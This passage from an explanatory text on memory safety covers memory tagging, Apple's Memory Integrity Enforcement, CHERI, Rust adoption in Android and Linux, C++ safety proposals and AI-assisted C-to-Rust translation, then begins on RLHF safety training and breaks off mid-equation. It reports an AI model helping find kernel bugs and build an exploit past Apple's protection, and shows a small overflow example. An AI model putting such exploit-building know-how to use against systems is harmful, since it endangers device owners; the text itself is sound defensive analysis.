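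$$\frac{1}{2^4} = \frac{1}{16} = 6.25\%.$$

An attack that depended on one chance tag match would work on about 62 phones out of 1,000 and cause an error on the other 938. An attacker who could keep trying would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts, since $1 - (15/16)^{11} \approx 0.51$. But each failure can crash the program and leave a record, which makes it hard for the attacker to stay hidden. If the memory manager always gives neighbouring blocks different tags, the common attack of overflowing from one block into the next always fails.

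The calculation holds only if the attacker doesn't know the tags, which is why Watson and colleagues class tagging as a probabilistic protection. On Google's Pixel phones, researchers used timing differences in the processor to learn tags and bypass the protection in Chrome and the Linux kernel. Like the tools that record bounds for each object, tagging misses an overflow from one field of a struct into the next, because both fields share a tag.

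### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple judged Arm's original scheme useful for finding bugs but too weak as a defence. *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, which introduced Apple's own version in September 2025, lists the main objections. In one mode, the processor reported a bad access only some time after it happened, which gave the attacker time to act. The processor also did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Apple worked with Arm on a stricter version, published in 2022, and spent about five years on the whole project.

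The finished system has three parts. The first is a set of memory managers that keep objects of different types on separate pages, so that an attacker who holds a pointer to a freed object cannot easily put a useful object of another type in the same place. The second is tagging, which covers small objects of similar types that an iPhone's 16-kilobyte pages are too large to separate. The third keeps the tags secret, including from attacks that time the processor's guesses about what it will do next.

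Dividing the work this way limited the slowdown, because the processor checks tags only where sorting by type is not enough. Apple's engineers could predict how many checks the operating system would need and design the chip for that number. The tags still use chip area, memory and some processor speed. Apple describes the effect on performance as minimal but does not publish a percentage. The protection is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. App developers can turn it on for their own programs, but Apple advises them to consider code that hashes, compares or does arithmetic on pointers, because the tag is now part of the pointer's value.

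Others used tagging as a defence before Apple. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) notes that GrapheneOS, an operating system popular on Pixel phones, had its own version. Google offered tagging to people who joined a programme for high-risk users. Apple was unusually well placed to turn it on for everyone, because it designs the chip, writes the operating system and sells the phone. Intel had no such control over the software that MPX needed.

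Apple's own attack team tried to break the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. The team tried to rebuild real exploit chains, which are sequences of exploits that together take over a device, and Apple published results for six of them. The team could not make any of these six work again, even after replacing the blocked bugs with new ones. It also tried recent bugs that it thought most likely to survive. A few had some effect, but too unreliably to support a full attack.

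This is stronger evidence than a test against old attacks alone, though it comes from the company that sells the product. Apple said it aimed to make attacks much more expensive for the makers of mercenary spyware, whose exploit chains already cost millions of dollars. It did not claim that the protection was perfect.

### The exploit of May 2026

Eight months later Calif, a small security company in Palo Alto, announced the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on a machine with Apple's new protection. The machine had an M5, the laptop chip to which Apple had extended the protection. Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and by 1 May they had a working exploit. It let someone with an ordinary user account take full control of the computer.

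Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout the exploit's development. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types. Getting past the new protection was harder for the model alone, and the human experts contributed most there. In August, *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) described an attempt to repeat part of the work with an AI agent running on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. After five days the agent had not gained full control. This was a single attempt with a different model, so it is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do, and no evidence about models released since.

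*Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) explained the two bugs in July, after Apple had fixed them in macOS 26.6. One was a type confusion, in which a program treats an object of one type as if it were another. The other was a read of uninitialised memory, in which the program handed over a block of memory without first clearing its old contents. Both bugs start with memory the program is entitled to use, so the tags match. At that point no pointer has left its object or outlived it, so even perfect checks for spatial and temporal errors could miss the first step of both.

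The exploit proves that an attacker can get past the protection on real hardware, and that a few experts with a good model could do it in about a week. It does not show that an attacker could take over an iPhone remotely. Calif's program was already running on the Mac, while spyware has to get onto the phone first and usually has to break out of an app as well. One success also doesn't show what fraction of bugs would remain exploitable under the protection, and that fraction determines how much harder the protection makes an attack.

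The fraction of bugs that remain usable despite a mitigation matters more as AI makes bugs easier to find. If, for illustration, one kernel bug in 100 remains usable, an attacker who finds 20 bugs a year can expect a usable one every five years, but one who finds 1,000 can expect ten every year. The mitigation still blocks the same share of bugs, but getting a usable one takes the attacker far less effort. If a protection removes a whole class of error, no bug in that class is usable, so finding more of them doesn't help the attacker.

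Defenders can use the same models. Blazakis and colleagues had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March, and Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) links AI-assisted discovery to the 273 flaws Apple fixed that month, some of which were unrelated to memory. The mitigation could remain effective if Apple finds and fixes bugs faster than attackers can use them, but its value would then depend on defenders staying ahead of attackers, as it did for canaries and address randomisation.

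### CHERI

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, is meant to end that race for some kinds of error. It replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, each of which holds an address, the bounds of the memory it may reach and permissions, such as whether the program may write there. The processor also keeps a hidden bit for each capability that marks it as genuine. If a program overwrites part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the bit, and the result no longer works as a pointer. A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and can't give the new one wider bounds than the original.

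A write to `scores[4]` falls outside the bounds in the capability, so the processor blocks it every time. This protection doesn't depend on a tag that an attacker could guess or a secret that could leak. The bug remains in the source code and may still crash the program, but an attacker can no longer use it to change `is_admin`.

Capabilities are fat pointers in hardware, and they bring back part of the old compatibility problem. On a 64-bit machine a capability takes 16 bytes, so the owner has to recompile any library that shares structs with the program. But Watson and colleagues say that most existing C and C++ source code needs few changes or none, and that engineers have adapted the FreeBSD operating system, the NGINX web server and the KDE desktop. Several of these researchers helped to design CHERI, but the programs they cite are large and ordinary, and research prototypes such as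 SoftBound were never applied to software on that scale.

Protecting freed memory takes more work because a capability's bounds stay the same after the program frees the object. The memory manager has to hold the block back while it searches memory for old capabilities and cancels them. The hidden bit makes this search possible by distinguishing pointers from numbers that look like them. Watson and colleagues name the time spent searching as one of the main overheads, along with larger pointers, extra traffic between processor and memory, and space on the chip. How much a program slows down depends on how many pointers it uses and how often it frees memory, so no single percentage describes the slowdown.

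CHERI also only partly prevents some errors, including both types in the 2026 exploit. It stops an attacker from using a type confusion to turn a plain number into a pointer, but Jacobs and colleagues find that an attacker might still get the program to use one genuine capability in place of another, and so redirect it to the wrong function. Preventing reads of uninitialised memory requires a further extension. By itself, CHERI fully prevents only access outside an object's bounds, which is valuable but narrower than preventing all memory errors.

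The largest obstacle is that all this needs new processors. Arm built one, Morello, to evaluate the design. CHERIoT is the closest to commercial use. Microsoft designed it for microcontrollers, the small chips inside devices such as sensors and locks. In February 2025 Watson and colleagues reported early adoption by several vendors and expected the first products as early as 2026. Small devices are an easier place to start because one company often supplies all the software and can recompile it.

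Phones and servers run code from thousands of suppliers. Chipmakers and software companies each have little reason to support capabilities before the other does. Watson and colleagues suggest rules that a government or large buyer might set. One would give smartphone makers five years to adopt at least probabilistic protection for pointers and fifteen to reach strong memory safety.

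## Writing only new code in a safe language: Android and Rust

Canaries, memory tags and capabilities protect C and C++ code that already exists. Around 2019, the developers of Android, Google's phone operating system, began moving new work to languages that exclude memory errors. They left the old C++ in place and changed it only to fix bugs.

Android already used the memory-safe languages Java and Kotlin for much of its software. *Secure by Design* (Rebert and Kern, 2024) explains that Java-style languages use a garbage collector, which usually slows programs down noticeably. Android therefore needed a different replacement for C++ in its low-level parts, and its developers chose Rust, which does most of its checking during compilation.

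### How Rust prevents memory errors

In Rust, every piece of data has one owner, usually a variable. The compiler inserts code that frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. If the program passes the data to another variable, that variable becomes the owner, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable.

Other parts of the program can borrow the data through a reference, which is a pointer with restrictions. A reference may not outlast the data it points to. The program may also have either any number of references that only read the data, or a single one that can change it, but never both at once. The second rule looks fussy until one sees what it prevents:

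```rust
let mut scores = vec![70, 80, 90];
let first = &scores[0];     // borrow the first slot
scores.push(100);           // may move the whole array
println!("{first}");        // may read freed memory
```

Adding a fourth score can force the program to copy the array to a larger block of memory and free the old one, which leaves `first` pointing at freed memory. The equivalent C++ compiles, but the Rust compiler rejects the program because the third line changes `scores` while `first` is still borrowing from it. This check adds no work when the program runs, but it also rejects some correct programs, which programmers then have to rearrange.

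Ownership doesn't prevent spatial errors, because the compiler often cannot know an index in advance. Rust handles these with bounds checks. The `set_score` function from the section on bounds checks becomes:

```rust
fn set_score(p: &mut [i32], i: usize, value: i32) {
    p[i] = value;    // checked: p includes the length
}
```

Here `p` is a fat pointer, which holds an address and a length. When Rust code calls a C library, it passes an ordinary pointer and a separate length. This avoids the compatibility problem that CCured and Cyclone had.

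The Rust compiler can't verify everything an operating system has to do, such as writing to a hardware device or calling a C function. Programmers put these operations in blocks marked `unsafe` and take responsibility for them. Most of Rust's checks still apply inside such a block, but the code can also follow pointers that the compiler hasn't checked. Rebert and Kern recommend that experts review this code and wrap it in interfaces that ordinary code can't misuse. Rust guarantees memory safety only if the unsafe code is correct and, as Jacobs and colleagues showed, no C code in the same program corrupts Rust's memory.

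### Why old code matters less than its size suggests

Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++, and Rebert and Kern consider a large-scale rewrite impractical. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that leaving this code in place doesn't mean giving up on safety, because most vulnerabilities are in code that programmers have recently written or changed. Engineers gradually find and fix the flaws in older code, and code that nobody edits gains no new ones.

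If the average vulnerability lasts $\lambda$ years and lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the share still present after $t$ years is $e^{-t/\lambda}$. Google's simulation used an average of 2.5 years. After five years that leaves

$$e^{-5/2.5} = e^{-2} \approx 0.135,$$

so five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Longer lifetimes, which Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source software, reduce that factor to 3.4.

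Suppose a team's new C++ has added 100 vulnerabilities a year for a long time. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, about a third of the vulnerabilities disappear each year, and the total settles at about 303, where the fixes balance the new arrivals. The team then starts writing new code in a safe language:

| Years after the change | All new code is safe | Half of new code is safe |
|---|---|---|
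| 0 | 303 | 303 |
| 1 | 203 | 253 |
| 3 | 91 | 197 |
| 5 | 41 | 172 |

If the team instead kept writing C++ and perfectly rewrote all code at least five years old, it would remove only 41 of the 303 vulnerabilities and still add 100 every year.

Half the new code is still in C++, so the amount of unsafe code keeps growing even as the number of vulnerabilities falls. Google's simulation produced the same surprising result. The number of vulnerabilities falls in any year when engineers fix more of them than they add.

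This argument is weakened by the fact that researchers can measure the lifetimes only of vulnerabilities that somebody has found, so the data omit flaws still hidden in old code. Google's hardened library uncovered bugs more than a decade old. If AI models make old code easier to search, attackers may find flaws there that the decay curve suggests are nearly gone. The decline also depends on somebody fixing the flaws, so an abandoned library does not become safer with age.

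### Android's results

Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google. In 2025 they fell below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink just because other kinds of flaw became more common.

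Android's developers achieved this while still writing a lot of C++. In Google's own low-level Android code, net additions of Rust matched those of C++ only in 2024 and slightly exceeded them in 2025. Google was also making its existing C++ safer during these years, and suggests that this may be why the results were better than its simulation predicted. The new languages therefore probably don't account for all of the improvement.

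The monthly totals for 2026 vary too much to show whether the trend continued. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports 25 flaws for October, and *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports 216 for November. The most prominent November flaw was an out-of-bounds write in a C++ file, which could let a remote attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything. The chipmaker MediaTek also reported critical out-of-bounds writes in its modem code, and suppliers like MediaTek don't have to follow Google's choice of language.

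Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million.

A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. If flaws occur independently and at random, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of flaws extends up to 5.6. That would be 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

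The comparison is also unfair because people have had many years to find flaws in the C and C++ code and much less time with the Rust code. If flaws last as long as Google assumes, people would find only about a third of those in a piece of code within a year. Tripling the high estimate for Rust to allow for this still leaves a roughly 300-fold gap.

Other differences are harder to correct for. Rust components may do easier work than the old C++ did, and the C++ record may include code written before modern testing tools existed. Vander Stoep describes the C and C++ figure only as historical data. Comparing Rust with new C++ from the same years would be more convincing.

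All these figures also come from Google. Watson and colleagues likewise count Rust among the strong protections, but Rebert and Kern co-wrote that report, so it isn't independent confirmation. There seems to be good evidence for a very large improvement, but not for the exact multiple.

### The overflow that a second protection stopped

The one flaw Google counted was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for reading AVIF images. Unsafe code could write past the end of a buffer. Google found and fixed the flaw in 2025, before any public release.

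Even without the fix, Android's default memory manager, Scudo, would have made the flaw unexploitable. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which the program is not allowed to access. This overflow ran continuously off the end of its buffer, so it would always hit a guard page and crash the program before it could corrupt other memory. Such crashes also helped engineers find the bug, but the crash reports slowed the diagnosis because they did not make clear that an overflow was the cause. Google has since corrected the reports.

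Scudo is only a mitigation, but here it covered a gap in a much stronger protection. Not every Android phone uses it, though Google is trying to get phone makers to make it mandatory. If the bug had shipped, phones without Scudo would not have had that protection.

One expected benefit of Rust is that developers can remove older protections and regain some speed. In Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, a Rust component that generates QR codes became 20 times faster when developers removed its sandbox, a barrier that isolates a component from the rest of the program. Removing the sandbox is reasonable for a small component written in safe code. But about 4% of Android's Rust is in unsafe blocks, and CrabbyAVIF shows why the code around those blocks still needs a second layer of protection.

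### Rust in the Linux kernel

Linux is a useful second case because Google doesn't control it, although Google's engineers contribute. Its developers accepted Rust into the kernel, the core of the operating system, as an experiment to find out whether a second language was worth the trouble. In December 2025 leading kernel developers, including Linus Torvalds, ended the experiment (Leemhuis's *Linux Kernel*). Miguel Ojeda, who leads the Rust work, wrote in the patch that removed the experimental label that "Rust is here to stay" (Ojeda's *rust* (2025)). By then Rust code in the kernel was running on millions of Android devices.

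Linux is following much the same plan as Android. Its developers are using Rust first for new drivers and subsystems rather than rewriting the kernel, according to Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'*. The graphics developers may go furthest, since in December 2025 they were about a year away from refusing new drivers in C, according to a news report that patrick_g (2025) quotes in *No resistance to change?*.

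The Rust effort is still small by Linux's standards. About 300 people had submitted Rust work, according to Ojeda's slides, *Rust for Linux* (2025), while more than 1,900 developers contributed to Linux in one nine-week cycle. Much of the work in 2026 has gone into basic support. The Rust Project's *Rust for Linux* aims to make the kernel compile without experimental language features and to support every type of processor that Linux runs on. The roadmap for this work has grown from one goal to thirteen in two years, according to the Rust Foundation's *Rust Program Manager Updates* (2026). New drivers are also in development. Whittaker's *Rust-Powered RAM Disks Move Closer to the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes a storage driver that a developer proposed in November.

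The kernel's Rust code has also had a vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) records a flaw in the Rust version of Binder, the driver that carries messages between parts of Android. A comment in the code explained why an unsafe operation on a list was safe, but the explanation was wrong because two parts of the program could use the list at the same time. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* says the flaw could only cause a crash, but its official severity score of 7.8 out of 10 was calculated on the assumption that an attacker could also read and change data.

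The entry appeared a month after Vander Stoep's count. Adding it would double Android's rate to 0.4 flaws per million lines, which would barely change the comparison with C++. Both known flaws came from unsafe code, where the compiler's guarantee depends on the programmer.

### Why developers adopted it

Rust saved Android's engineers time, unlike most of the protections in the previous two sections. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes and need about 20% fewer revisions. Engineers have to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Undoing a change can also hold up other teams, so having fewer changes to undo probably matters more than the faster reviews.

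Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. But nobody assigned the languages at random. If teams tend to use Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for changes to tangled old ones, the Rust changes would go more smoothly in any language. Some of the advantage also took time to appear. Review times improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep suspects happened because the team had gained experience with Rust. Other organisations can expect to need time to learn Rust before they see the full advantage.

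This worked only because Android could adopt Rust without replacing its C++. Google funded work on connecting the two languages, including a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation and tools such as Crubit and autocxx. A new Rust component can call an old C++ library as it is, whereas Fil-C's users must recompile the library first. Android's developers could start with one component and keep shipping phones. By Android 13, in 2022, the system contained about 1.5 million lines of Rust. Google has since replaced some old code where the risk is greatest, such as Chromium's parsers for PNG images and web fonts, but it could choose those cases one at a time.

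## The C++ standard and the cost of rewriting

Android's developers could adopt Rust partly because Google paid for tools that connect it to C++. Many other owners of C++ code can't pay for such tools, and a safe version of C++ itself would help them most. WG21, the international committee that maintains the C++ standard, decides whether to make the language safe. It finishes a new version of the standard about every three years, and it is now adding safety to the whole language four decades after programmers began to rely on it.

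### Safe C++

Baxter and Mazakas (2024), in *Safe C++*, proposed adding Rust's main checks to the language. Sean Baxter had already built a working version in his own compiler, Circle. A programmer would use it like this:

```cpp
#feature on safety             // new rules, for this file only
#include <std2.h>              // a new, safe library

int main() safe {
  std2::vector<int> scores { 70, 80, 90 };
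  for (int s : scores)
    if (s > 85)
      mut scores.push_back(s); // the compiler rejects this line
}
```

The loop adds a score to the array while reading from it, the same mistake as in the earlier Rust example. Ordinary C++ accepts the equivalent code, but Safe C++ applies Rust's borrowing rules and rejects it. The old rules still apply to old files, and programmers mark unchecked operations `unsafe`, as in Rust.

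The best argument for this design is that moving from C++ to Rust is slow. Rust has no function overloading, templates, inheritance or exceptions, all of which C++ programs use heavily. Tools that connect the languages therefore handle a few common types well and the rest badly. With Safe C++, a company could write its next component with Rust's memory-safety guarantees in a language its engineers mostly know.

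The main difficulty is the standard library. C++ programs usually mark a stretch of a container with two objects, one for the beginning and one for the end, and the compiler can't tell whether both belong to the same container. The library's owning pointer, `std::unique_ptr`, becomes empty when the program moves its contents elsewhere, and following an empty pointer is undefined behaviour. Safe C++ replaces such types with new ones. *Memory Safety without Lifetime Parameters* (Baxter, 2024) also argues that it isn't feasible to make the language's existing references memory-safe.

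A committee participant who blogs as cor3ntin thought this made Safe C++ closer to a successor language than an extension. In *Legacy Safety*, cor3ntin (2024) accepted that the method works and called it the least impractical way to get memory safety at compile time. But any code would need a costly rewrite to become safe, nobody had offered to fund or lead the years of work, and Google and other large companies had reduced their involvement in the committee.

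### Profiles

Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, and Herb Sutter, a long-standing leader of the committee, favoured "profiles", which are sets of rules that a programmer can switch on for existing C++ code. A profile may ban a dangerous operation, such as treating the bytes of one type as if they were another type, or add a check that is made when the program runs.

Sutter's case rests on the amount of old code. In a January 2025 post on the same blog as *Poll*, Sutter wrote that the world's programmers can write or rewrite only so much code in a year, so the committee could do most for security by improving existing programs without anyone editing them. Sutter thought a 98% improvement, which was a target and had not been measured, was achievable in four areas: type errors, bounds, uninitialised data and the use of freed memory.

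cor3ntin objected that researchers have analysed C++ source code for decades and know the limits of doing so. To find every use of freed memory, a compiler needs to know how long each reference stays valid, and most C++ code doesn't record this. Clang, a widely used C++ compiler, had an experimental warning for such errors that its developers presented around 2018 and never finished. cor3ntin also saw a large gap between 99% and 100%, because a reviewer who knows that a tool misses some errors still has to treat all the code as unsafe.

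I think the two sides were partly answering different questions. Android's results support Baxter's emphasis on new code, where a strict rule is easy to adopt because there is no existing code to rewrite. Google's hardened library supports Sutter's emphasis on old code, since it found many old bugs and barely slowed programs down. But the library checks bounds, which is the easy part of memory safety. Profiles would also have to deal with freed memory, for which there was much less evidence.

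### What the committee chose

The committee's safety group voted in Wrocław in November 2024, after 20 minutes of argument about whether to hold the poll at all. Ranns (2024), in *WG21 November 2024 Hybrid meeting*, recorded the answers to the question of which proposal to prioritise:

| Answer | Votes |
|---|---|
| Profiles | 19 |
| Both | 11 |
| Neutral | 6 |
| Safe C++ | 9 |

Of the 45 voters, 30 wanted to prioritise profiles, alone or with Safe C++, and 20 wanted to prioritise Safe C++, alone or with profiles. The vote was a preference, and a less decisive rejection of Safe C++ than it later sounded. The minutes record that the proposal's original author was not in a position to continue. In June 2025 Baxter confirmed that work on Safe C++ had stopped, according to Slashdot's *C++ Committee Prioritizes 'Profiles' Over Rust-Style Safety Model Proposal*.

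cor3ntin described the choice as one between a proven solution that would be hard to deploy and a deployable one that nobody had shown to be effective. Profiles also had the attraction of speed, because their supporters hoped to include them in C++26. That hope lasted three months. In February 2025 the committee decided that profiles were not ready, as WG21 (2025) reported, and moved them to a separate document that compiler developers could try out.

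Progress since then has been slow. In 2026 the safety group abandoned one of its meetings because nobody was available to take notes, according to the WG21 minutes. In June it decided to write a specification for profiles, which it hopes to include in C++29.

The evidence for restricting existing C++ has improved, though. In March 2026 Oliver Hunt of Apple told the committee that engineers had applied such restrictions to about 4 million lines of WebKit, the code behind the Safari browser. Hunt said the current rules would have prevented most of WebKit's past exploits. Apple wrote and assessed these rules itself, and rules that stop known exploits are easier to design than rules that stop future ones. Still, WebKit is a large working program that uses such restrictions, which cor3ntin had found missing in 2024.

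The idea behind Safe C++ has also returned. Bauman, Doumler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should C++ be a memory-safe language?* that restrictions alone can never make C++ memory-safe. If C++ banned every operation that can cause undefined behaviour, it would have no way to follow a pointer, so the language needs safe replacements for what it bans. They don't commit to Baxter's design. They expect that new library functions could often wrap the old ones, which would reduce the work. In November 2025 the safety group voted 18 to 2, with 5 neutral, to encourage a design along these lines. The main language group had not yet decided whether C++ should aim for this at all.

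### What C++26 contains

C++26 has two safety changes that apply to existing code. One concerns local variables that a program reads before giving them a value:

```cpp
int is_admin;                 // the programmer forgot "= 0"
if (is_admin) show_secrets();
```

Until now this was undefined behaviour, and in practice the variable often held whatever an earlier function had left in that memory, which an attacker could sometimes influence. In C++26 the read is still an error, but the compiler chooses the variable's value independently of what the program did before, so an attacker can no longer influence it. The compiler may still choose a value other than zero, in which case this program would show its secrets to everyone. The change covers only local variables, not memory that the program requests as it runs.

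The other change is a standard version of the hardened library. Among other things, it checks indexes into arrays and strings, attempts to remove an item from an empty container, and reads of an empty `std::optional` (Dargo, 2026, *C++26*). The committee left out operations such as erasing an element at a given position, because checking whether the position is valid would be more complicated.

Sutter says programmers get both improvements just by recompiling. For the library, this is a slight overstatement, because the standard doesn't specify how each compiler should turn the checks on, and programmers will probably have to set an option. Companies also have to move to C++26 first. In 2024 cor3ntin noted that most were still using C++17, a version from 2017.

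The C++26 standard is late. Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done (again)!*, reports that it failed its first international approval ballot, the first C++ standard to do so. Five countries voted against it because of contracts, a feature that lets programmers state conditions a function relies on, such as `pre(x > 0)`. Several countries wanted a way to guarantee that a program would never continue after breaking such a condition. In November 2026 the committee added a way to do this, kept contracts by 111 votes to 9, and prepared for a second ballot.

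The delay matters less because compilers already include much of C++26, and Apple and Google hardened their libraries without waiting for the standard. But it shows how many people have to agree before C++ can change. Apple could impose rules on WebKit by itself, but WG21 needs the consent of national bodies whose users have very different needs.

### Who pays for safety

Instead of waiting for the committee, companies could rewrite their old code in a safe language. Watson and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs around $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. The estimate is a rough guide to scale. It comes from a slide that Dan Wallach of DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed to prospective bidders for a programme to make such rewriting cheaper. At that price, rewriting 200 million lines would cost $200 billion.

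Adding safety to the existing code can be far cheaper. Apple's engineers annotate about 2,000 lines of C an hour. If an hour of an engineer's time costs $200, annotation costs 10 cents a line, one ten-thousandth of the estimated cost of rewriting. Apple's annotations provide only bounds checks, which is less protection than a rewrite would give. But even if the estimate for rewriting is ten times too high, annotation costs a thousandth as much.

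Watson and colleagues suggest that companies underinvest in safety because of a market failure. A company saves money now by leaving its code unsafe, while the harm comes later and falls mostly on others, such as hospitals that lose their files to ransomware. Watson and colleagues compare the software market with the car industry before safety regulation, when drivers bought kits to fix badly designed cars. Software buyers now spend heavily on security products meant to contain the flaws in other products, and the security products add complexity and risks of their own.

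Buyers who would pay for safer software also have no widely accepted way to request or verify even stack canaries without naming a particular vendor's technology, and no agreed scale on which to compare canaries with Rust or CHERI. A vendor that spends more on strong protection can't easily prove that its product is better than one with a cheap mitigation. Watson and colleagues therefore want standards with several levels of assurance, so that a buyer could ask for strong memory safety and let vendors decide how to provide it. Bauman and colleagues found a similar gap at WG21, the C++ standards committee, which had no agreed definition of a memory-safe language.

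This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that companies should rewrite everything. If a rewrite costs $1,000 a line, leaving much old code alone could be the right choice even for a company that paid for all the harm caused by flaws in its code. The case for a market failure is stronger where protection is cheap and vendors still omit it. The argument also doesn't apply everywhere, since Android's engineers saved time by using Rust and needed no outside pressure to continue.

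Watson and colleagues still expect the change to take decades. On their timeline, nearly all new security-critical systems become memory-safe between 2028 and 2037, and nearly all other new systems between 2038 and 2047. They warn that a government could slow the change by requiring a technology before it is ready, because a failed mandate would discredit the whole effort.

### Pressure from governments

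Governments began to push for memory safety in 2022, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on it. In December 2023 the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom called on vendors to draw up roadmaps towards memory-safe code. The White House followed with a report in February 2024, and that August CISA published a guide to help software buyers demand better security.

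None of this guidance forced a company to change its code. Sutter pointed out in January 2025 that even the executive orders on cybersecurity might not last, since one president had issued all the major ones that could affect C++ and the next could cancel them. By February the White House report was in the archive of the Biden administration's website. Sutter expected more from laws then in progress in the United States and the European Union that would make software producers liable for harm. Such laws would address the market failure directly by making vendors pay for some of the damage.

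By 2026 the guidance had clearly affected the C++ committee. cor3ntin noted that engineers had known how to check array indexes since 1984, and thought the committee's sudden interest in safety came mainly from fear of what governments might do. Bauman and colleagues still cited the official recommendations as a reason for the committee to decide on its goal. The pressure helped put safety on the agenda, but it may also have encouraged the rush to promise profiles by C++26.

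### Whether AI makes rewriting cheap

Wallach's DARPA programme, TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), combines language models with formal analysis of the code. Hall (2026), in *Ghosts in the Silicon*, describes three conflicting aims. The Rust program should do what the C program did on legitimate input, run at a similar speed, and look like something a skilled Rust programmer would write. A line-by-line translation can keep the behaviour and speed, but it tends to be hard to read and full of `unsafe` blocks. Reorganising the program makes it safer and clearer, but creates more chances to change what it does or slow it down.

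Hall gives an example from a talk by Wallach, which in outline is:

```c
char buff[8];
int success = 0;
strcpy(buff, argv[1]);    /* copies the typed password, however long */
if (!strcmp(buff, "s3cr8tpw")) success = 1;
if (success) printf("Welcome!\n");
```

A long wrong password can overflow `buff` and change `success`, and the program then lets the user in. The Rust translation stores the input in a string that can be any length, names it `password`, and removes `success`. It also exits cleanly if the user types nothing, a case the C program didn't handle.

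This small program also shows why it is hard to say what a correct translation is. The right password has eight characters, and C adds a zero byte to mark the end, so entering it writes nine bytes into an eight-byte array. If `success` comes next in memory, the extra zero overwrites a variable that is already zero, and nothing changes. But the write is undefined behaviour, so strictly there is no defined behaviour for the translation to preserve, and the translator has to work out what the programmer meant. That is easy for a password check, but much harder in a large program where other code may depend on behaviour nobody intended.

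AI translation into Rust can provide memory safety without anyone having to trust the model. The Rust compiler applies the same checks to code from a model as to code from a person, and reviewers can search for the `unsafe` blocks. However, the compiler can't check whether the new program still does its job. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but someone has to decide which differences are mistakes and which are fixes.

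That checking limits the savings. Suppose $400 of the $1,000 per line pays for writing the new code and $600 for reviewing, testing and deploying it. Even if AI translated the code for free, rewriting a billion lines would still cost $600 billion. Rewriting would become cheap only if AI also took over most of the checking.

Rewriting can also introduce errors, which matters especially for old code. Suppose a million lines of new C++ contain 1,000 memory-safety flaws, about the rate Google reports for its C and C++. If the flaws have the same average lifetime as in Google's simulation, about 135 remain after five years. A translator that removed all 135 but introduced 100 new mistakes per million lines would have gained little. Few of the new mistakes would be memory errors, so most would probably be less dangerous, but they would appear in code that had been working.

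The TRACTOR example is therefore good evidence that a model can recover a programmer's intention in a very short program. Hall doesn't report the size, cost or error rate of any larger translation, and a company would need those figures to decide whether to translate its own code. In February 2025 Watson and colleagues thought it was entirely unclear when or even whether automatic translation would succeed. Models have become much better at programming since then, so that doubt may be out of date.

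Their warning about waiting is still relevant. They feared that companies expecting research to make safety cheaper would put off investing in it, leaving users exposed for decades. They also worried that language models would produce unsafe code faster than anyone could secure it. A company that now writes its new code in a safe language avoids both problems, and will have less old code to translate if translation becomes cheaper.

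## Safety training after pretraining

When engineers translate C into Rust, a compiler checks the result for memory errors. Safety training changes a language model's weights after pretraining, and no compiler can check those weights, so developers have to judge the model by testing how it responds.

### Refusals, rewards and a penalty

Developers usually start post-training by training the model to predict good answers to example requests. For harmful requests, these answers are refusals. The answer to a request for help breaking into a house, for example, might begin "I cannot fulfill your request". The training loss is the same as in pretraining, but it is computed only on the tokens of the answer.

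RLHF comes next. The model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. If training pursued the score alone, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

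Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is an answer and $r$ is its reward. The new model is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the pretrained model, usually after it has learned from the examples. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$, is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

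This problem has an exact solution:

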